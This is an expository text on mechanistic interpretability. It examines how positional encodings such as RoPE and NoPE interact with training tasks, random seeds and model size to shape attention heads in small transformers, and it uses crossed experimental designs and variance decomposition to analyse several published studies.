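A small effect isn't conclusive either, because other heads may compensate. When Xu removed the heads in Pythia that attend to the correct name, accuracy rose by 7 points, and when Xu removed the other group of name-attending heads, it fell by 33. Removing both groups at once lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model slightly favour the wrong name. The heads that attend to the correct name had seemed dispensable only while the other group was still working.

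## Varying architecture and task together in small models

Changing only a model's task, or only its architecture, can't show whether the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose researchers train small models with RoPE or with no positional encoding (NoPE), either on a task about positions or on a symbolic task, where only the identity of the tokens matters. They then measure how much weight a head gives to the previous token. With invented figures, the results might be:

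| | Positional task | Symbolic task |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| NoPE | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For the NoPE model on the symbolic task, adding RoPE alone leaves the attention weight unchanged, and switching to the positional task alone raises it by 0.2. If these effects were additive, making both changes would give a weight of 0.3, but the actual weight is 0.9. For the RoPE model on the positional task, removing RoPE alone lowers the weight by 0.6, and switching to the symbolic task alone lowers it by 0.8. Adding these effects predicts a weight of −0.5, which is impossible. Only a crossed design, which tests all four combinations, can reveal this error.

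The average of the four cells is 0.35. The RoPE cells average 0.15 above it and the NoPE cells 0.15 below, while the positional cells average 0.25 above it and the symbolic cells 0.25 below. If these effects simply added up, RoPE on the positional task would score 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.75. The remaining 0.15 is the *interaction*, and every other cell misses its additive prediction by the same amount, up or down. Squaring each effect and summing over the four cells gives

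$$4(0.15)^2 + 4(0.25)^2 + 4(0.15)^2 = 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.43 .$$

Architecture therefore accounts for 21% of the variation between cells, task for 58% and their interaction for 21%.

These shares depend on which designs the researchers compare. If they replaced NoPE with an encoding that also scored 0.9 and 0.1, architecture and interaction would both account for 0%.

Whether two effects appear to interact can also depend on the scale of measurement. As with Gibson's positional and content factors, effects that add exactly in the logits can look like an interaction in the attention weights. Rescaling can't remove the interaction in the table, because the encoding affects only one of the two tasks.

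With only one model per cell, an interaction can't be distinguished from chance variation between seeds, so each cell needs several seeds to estimate that variation. The interaction in the table is the difference between two differences, (0.9 − 0.1) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.6. If weights vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$ and each cell has $n$ seeds, its standard error is $2s/\sqrt{n}$. With five seeds, the standard error is 0.09 if $s=0.1$, which makes the interaction clear, but 0.27 if $s=0.3$, which puts the interaction only a little over two standard errors from zero.

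### A real two-by-two comparison

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, come close to this design. They trained six-layer transformers with 16 heads per layer on two artificial tasks, using five seeds. In the distance task, the model must say how far apart two trigger words are, choosing among ranges of distances. In the counting task, it must say how many words from a list of 20 triggers a text contains, wherever they are. The accuracies for RoPE and NoPE were:

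| | Distance task | Counting task |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| NoPE | 3.5% | 77.7% |

By the same calculation as before, architecture accounts for 35% of the variation, task for 14% and their interaction for 51%. The task's share means little, because one task may simply be harder. The reversal between tasks is more robust, since RoPE is 89 points ahead on distance and 8 points behind on counting, and no rescaling of either task's scores would change which design wins. The paper reports less than 5% variation between seeds. If that means a standard deviation of at most 5 points, the interaction is far larger than chance would produce, while the 8-point gap on counting is about 2.6 standard errors.

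Gu, Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each encoding combines position with content. RoPE multiplies the two, so a head can make a word's relevance depend on its distance. T5's relative bias and ALiBi add a number that doesn't depend on the word. On the distance task, RoPE did best and an absolute encoding came second, while ALiBi did poorly and T5's bias failed. ALiBi did worst on counting, which fits the idea that a fixed preference for nearby words hurts performance when position is irrelevant.

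The explanation doesn't fully account for the results of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, in which each head adds a logit computed with rotation to one computed without it. This design scored 88.3% on distance and 97.4% on counting. NoPE has no positional encoding to interfere with counting, yet it scored almost 20 points lower on that task, so some other feature of DeepSeek's design must have helped. A stack of causal layers can recover positions even without an encoding, so NoPE's failure on distance may be one of learning. The paper instead suggests that NoPE has no means of linking content to position.

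#### One head that does most of the work

Gu, Chen and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero to see where the models handled distance. In the RoPE model trained on the distance task, removing a single head in the first layer lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing any other head made little difference. An eight-layer model gave the same result. They call this the "single-head deposit pattern" and did not find it with RoPE on the counting task or with NoPE on the distance task.

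The comparison between tasks is informative because the RoPE model's accuracy on counting was high enough to fall substantially. The comparison with NoPE is uninformative because that model was right only 3.5% of the time, so its accuracy could not have fallen by 60 points. The model with absolute encoding provides better evidence about architecture, since it learned the distance task and relied on several early heads instead of one.

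Further experiments support a link with RoPE. Adding an absolute encoding to a RoPE model spread the work across heads in the first layer, but a dominant head reappeared in deeper layers. When only one or two heads had RoPE and the others had no encoding, accuracy on the distance task stayed close to its best, so the task doesn't need many positional heads. No single head was indispensable in DeepSeek's design.

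Gu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is an intrinsic property of RoPE. Their results support the narrower claim that the architecture tends to produce the pattern only when the task is suitable, since the same architecture doesn't produce it on the counting task.

Their mathematical argument also falls short of inevitability. It says that RoPE gives one head a small early advantage, which grows as the training signal passes back through the layers. The advantage is certain only if the training signal is strong enough. For ALiBi, they prove that some batch of examples exists in which the corresponding signals cancel, which doesn't mean that they cancel in ordinary batches. The growth also depends on the model. Per layer, the advantage changes by a factor of at least

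$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,(1+\beta),$$

where $\alpha$ bounds how much a layer distorts the signal and $\beta$ is the gain from attention. With $\alpha=0.1$, this factor is above 1 only if $\beta$ is above 0.22.

### Training data that favour one end of the text

Wu and colleagues crossed three factors: the mask, the positional encoding and the positions that mattered in the training data. Their networks have two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier. The input is eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query item that the network must label. The test items come from classes absent from the training data, so the network has to find the label in the input.

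To measure a preference for one position over another, they put identical items at both positions and tested accuracy with the correct answer at each. They then calculated the difference between the two accuracies and averaged this difference over five runs.

When the answers in training were always at the first or last item, networks with a sinusoidal encoding or RoPE learned to favour both ends, with or without a causal mask. A causal network with NoPE learned to favour only the beginning. Wu and colleagues then trained networks on answers that were always first, always in the middle or always last. Networks with either encoding learned to favour whichever position held the answers, while causal NoPE networks were still biased towards the beginning. The data's effect therefore depends on the architecture, which a study of RoPE alone or NoPE alone would not have shown.

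The network with neither a mask nor an encoding necessarily showed no clear preference, because it had no way to match each label to its item.

Kazemnejad and colleagues proposed that a causal NoPE model can imitate a positional encoding. Wu and colleagues argue against this, because a model that did so should be able to learn a preference for any position. They suggest that the mask merely favours early tokens, as in their collapse theorem. Their result does not establish this, because Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction needs an opening marker and a feed-forward network between the attention layers, and the networks tested have neither. A NoPE transformer with both might still learn to favour the last item.

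In a separate comparison, the correct position was random in training, so any positional preference had to come from something other than where the correct items appeared. Adding layers strengthened the preference for early items with every positional encoding. RoPE weakened this preference, and an ALiBi-style penalty with a slope of 0.8 weakened it more.

These results all concern accuracy, but Wu and colleagues measured attention itself. They counted how often a token that could attend to a given position gave it more than 0.2 of its weight. Under a causal mask, the first token stood out. When they let the first two, four or six tokens attend to one another and all later tokens attend to them, sinks formed at every token in that group. The mask therefore helps determine where sinks form, though the measure needs a baseline. In a 17-token text, even causal attention spread equally over all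 available positions gives the first token a score of 0.24, because each of the first four tokens can attend to at most four positions.

### Rotation speeds for three tasks

Urrutia and colleagues made the architecture simpler still, with one layer, one head and a single pair of rotating coordinates. They trained separate models with ten rotation speeds, from no rotation to one full turn over 33 tokens. The tasks were:

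- *Index.* The last token is a number, and the model must return the symbol at that position.
- *Retrieval.* The text is a list of symbols paired with numbers, and the model must return the number paired with the final symbol.
- *Partial induction.* This is retrieval, except that the final symbol occurs at least twice in the list and the model must use its last occurrence.

A purely symbolic head can't solve the index task because its output stays the same when two earlier tokens swap places, even though the right answer can change. A purely positional head can't solve retrieval, since the same swap can change its output when the right answer hasn't changed. This second result assumes that the model has no feed-forward network to work out the answer from a poorly weighted average of the tokens.

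In the trained models, slow rotation was too weak for the index task and fast rotation ruined retrieval, so the best speed depended on the task. Urrutia and colleagues don't mention repeating runs with different seeds, so small differences between neighbouring speeds could be due to chance, but the reversal between tasks is what the theory predicts.

In the index task, the keys all came to point in nearly the same direction, and the angle of the query encoded the requested position. The head is positional by the swap test, since the earlier symbols don't affect where it attends. But its attention pattern still depends on content, because changing the last token from 5 to 9 shifts its attention to a different position.

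Partial induction needs both kinds of information, and no model with a single speed solved it. A model with one unrotated pair and one slowly rotating pair did. The unrotated pair finds the right symbol, and the other gives a small advantage to the nearer copy:

$$a_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j + \cos\big(\theta(i-j)\big).$$

Here the vectors $v$ stand for symbols and have length 1. With 16 symbols spaced evenly around a circle, the closest wrong symbol is a sixteenth of a turn from the right one. The second pair must therefore rotate by less than a sixteenth of a turn over the whole text. Otherwise, a wrong symbol nearby in the text can outscore a right one further away.

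#### Three ways to get a U shape

When the rotation was too slow for the index task, accuracy fell most for positions in the middle of the text. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this to the number of nearby tokens with similar logits. With five positions, a rotation of half a radian per token and logits equal to the cosine of the angle, the correct token gets a weight of 0.32 if the question is about position 1. It gets only 0.25 if the question is about position 3, because it has near neighbours on both sides. In retrieval with too much rotation, accuracy was instead highest in the middle.

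The same architecture can therefore produce a U or an upside-down U, depending on the task. Wu and colleagues got a U from training data that favoured both ends, and Chowdhury found one in the influence profile of untrained networks, so researchers cannot infer the cause of a model's accuracy curve from its shape.

### The same architecture on number and letter tasks

In a follow-up, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues trained the same architecture on two tasks with the same structure. The model has 12 layers with one head each and uses RoPE. Both tasks require it to follow a chain of one to four steps through 17 tokens, starting from the last token.

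In the number task, each number specifies how many places to step back, and the chain ends at a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair. From "AG", the model must go to the earlier pair that begins with G. If that pair is "GD", the model goes next to the one that begins with D, and it continues until it reaches a pair with a number, such as "D2". The two tasks have vocabularies of similar size (136 and 128 tokens) and equal shares of each chain length.

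The number task produced both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task produced only symbolic ones. In the number task, positional heads appeared one after another during training, and the model learned one-step chains first and longer ones later. In the letter task, the model learned all four chain lengths at about the same time, when the last symbolic head formed in layer 11. The order of learning therefore depended on which heads a task needed as well as on the number of steps.

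The inspected attention patterns suggest that, on the number task, a positional head attends to the token at the stated distance back and copies it if it is a letter. Letters therefore move forward along the chain, one step per layer, until the answer reaches the last token. Symbolic heads then appear to keep it there through the remaining layers. A positional head could also have kept it there, so training produced a symbolic solution that the task did not require.

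This experiment fills one row of the two-by-two table. The architecture was the same, so the different mix of heads must come from what the models trained on. The missing row would test whether ALiBi or NoPE produces the same contrast.

#### Longer inputs

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues then lengthened the texts by adding tokens at the start that the models did not need to attend to. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to length 850. Accuracy on the number task broke down almost as soon as the texts exceeded the training length.

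They had predicted a contrast of this kind from the gap between the highest and second-highest logit in hand-built heads with a single rotation speed. For the number task, the gap at length $n$ is at most

$$\min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\},$$

because in a long text some wrong token is always close to a whole number of turns away from the right one. The limit falls from 0.07 at length 17 to 0.002 at length 100. For the letter task, it is $1-\cos(\omega-n\theta)$, where $\omega$ is the angle between neighbouring letters. With eight letters and the slow rotation typical of the trained model's second layer, 0.0027 radians per token, it falls only from 0.26 to 0.13.

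The formula gets the direction right but doesn't describe the trained model exactly. With these values, the letter limit reaches zero at around 290 tokens, but the model was still more than 90% accurate at 850. It presumably benefits from slower coordinate pairs or from several heads working together.

### Whether a pattern forms can depend on the seed

Chance can decide whether an attention pattern exists at all, whereas the error term in a crossed design usually stands for small random differences. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. On a prompt that required continuing a repeated string, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the right answer. At smaller sizes, some seeds never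 did. The models that learned it did so at widely different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

Success came abruptly, together with recognisable patterns such as attention to the previous token and to an earlier copy. To test whether these patterns were responsible, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a prompt into the checkpoint before it. Patterns from up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. However, they chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which inflates the result, and consecutive checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart. Still, the rest of the earlier model could evidently already use the patterns.

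Baherwani and colleagues found the same bottleneck in small transformers trained on an artificial task with a known solution. The input is 16 random bits, and each of 16 output bits depends on whether three particular input bits include an odd or even number of ones. The model learned the outputs one at a time, in sudden jumps, and the order varied between seeds. When they added a bonus to the logits of the correct input bits, training succeeded almost at once.

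This kind of luck makes averages misleading. Suppose a head gives the previous token 0.9 of its weight in the 60% of seeds where the pattern forms and 0.1 in the others. The average is 0.58, but no model has a weight near that. If researchers train three models of each of two designs, and both designs have a 60% success rate, the number of successes will still differ by at least two about one time in five. Researchers should therefore report how many seeds formed the pattern and when, as well as its average strength.

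The effect of architecture on learning depends on the task. Baherwani and colleagues compared transformers with MLP-Mixer, which mixes tokens using a learned matrix that is the same for every input. MLP-Mixer did much better on the task with sets of bits. It did worse on cellular automata, where each cell's next state depends on its immediate neighbours and the model must work out the rule from earlier states. MLP-Mixer has to learn the neighbourhood separately for each position, whereas attention can represent it once as a distance. The effect of the number of heads also depends on the task. With the total width held at 128, a transformer with 128 one-dimensional heads learned the bit task quickly but was slow on the automata, apparently because each head needs room to store information about the rule.

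#### Different solutions to one counting task

Different seeds can also lead to solutions of very different quality. In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) trained small encoder-decoder models to count the ones inside each of four bracketed regions in a string of zeros and ones. They tested each combination of mask and positional encoding with three seeds. Models without a causal mask failed. Among the causal models, NoPE gave the best single result but varied most between seeds, while RoPE found good solutions more often. The best RoPE models worked the same way as the best NoPE model, by relying on coordinates that RoPE hardly rotates.

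Because softmax weights sum to 1, a head that attends only to the ones in a region outputs the same average however many there are. To count them, the head must also attend to another token. If it gives equal logits to the ones and to an opening marker, the marker's weight is 1/2 with a single one, 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three, so the count can be recovered from that weight. The best model used the opening marker in this way. The most accurate NoPE model without a marker used the closing brackets instead, and another model used the zeros.

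These solutions did similarly well on texts like those in training. The one that used closing brackets failed when the number of regions changed, and the one that used zeros failed when the text became shorter. The model needs a reference token because attention weights must sum to one and the task requires counting, but these two constraints don't determine which token it uses. That depends partly on whether the input has a marker, not only on the seed.

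### From one head to large models

A model with one head per layer has only one attention pattern in each layer for everything that layer does. Large models can divide the work, which weakens some conclusions from small ones. For example, Ran-Milo's proof that a sink is necessary holds only for one head per layer. Likewise, a single rotation speed forces a choice between the index and retrieval tasks, but a normal RoPE head has dozens of speeds and can use different ones for different tasks. The reversal in Urrutia and colleagues' models is therefore unlikely to appear in a large model's accuracy. It is more likely to appear in which coordinates a head uses, as in Gemma's split between slow symbolic pairs and moderately fast positional ones.

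Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues also gave one-step versions of their tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, without letting them reason first. At length 32, all three scored above 88% on letters and below 50% on numbers. At length 100, they scored above 65% on letters and below 10% on numbers. These results agree with those from the small models, but they measure only accuracy. The larger models' attention patterns aren't public, and counting back a stated number of places could be hard for other reasons, such as how the models divide text into tokens.

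The artificial tasks also involve only positional patterns. Ordinary text seldom rewards position alone, and a head trained on it can learn a mixture of rules. Baherwani and colleagues caution that patterns such as induction, where the target depends on content, may be learned differently. Their Pythia results do include copying, but only in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

"Task" also means something different in the two settings. In the small models, each task has its own training run and weights. A large language model learns many tasks at once, and which of its existing abilities it uses depends on the prompt. The number and letter experiment shows that different training tasks can produce different heads. A large model could contain both kinds of head and run all of them on every prompt, with only their usefulness changing. Testing this would require training several large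 models with different encodings, each with several seeds on the same data, then running them on the same texts under different instructions.
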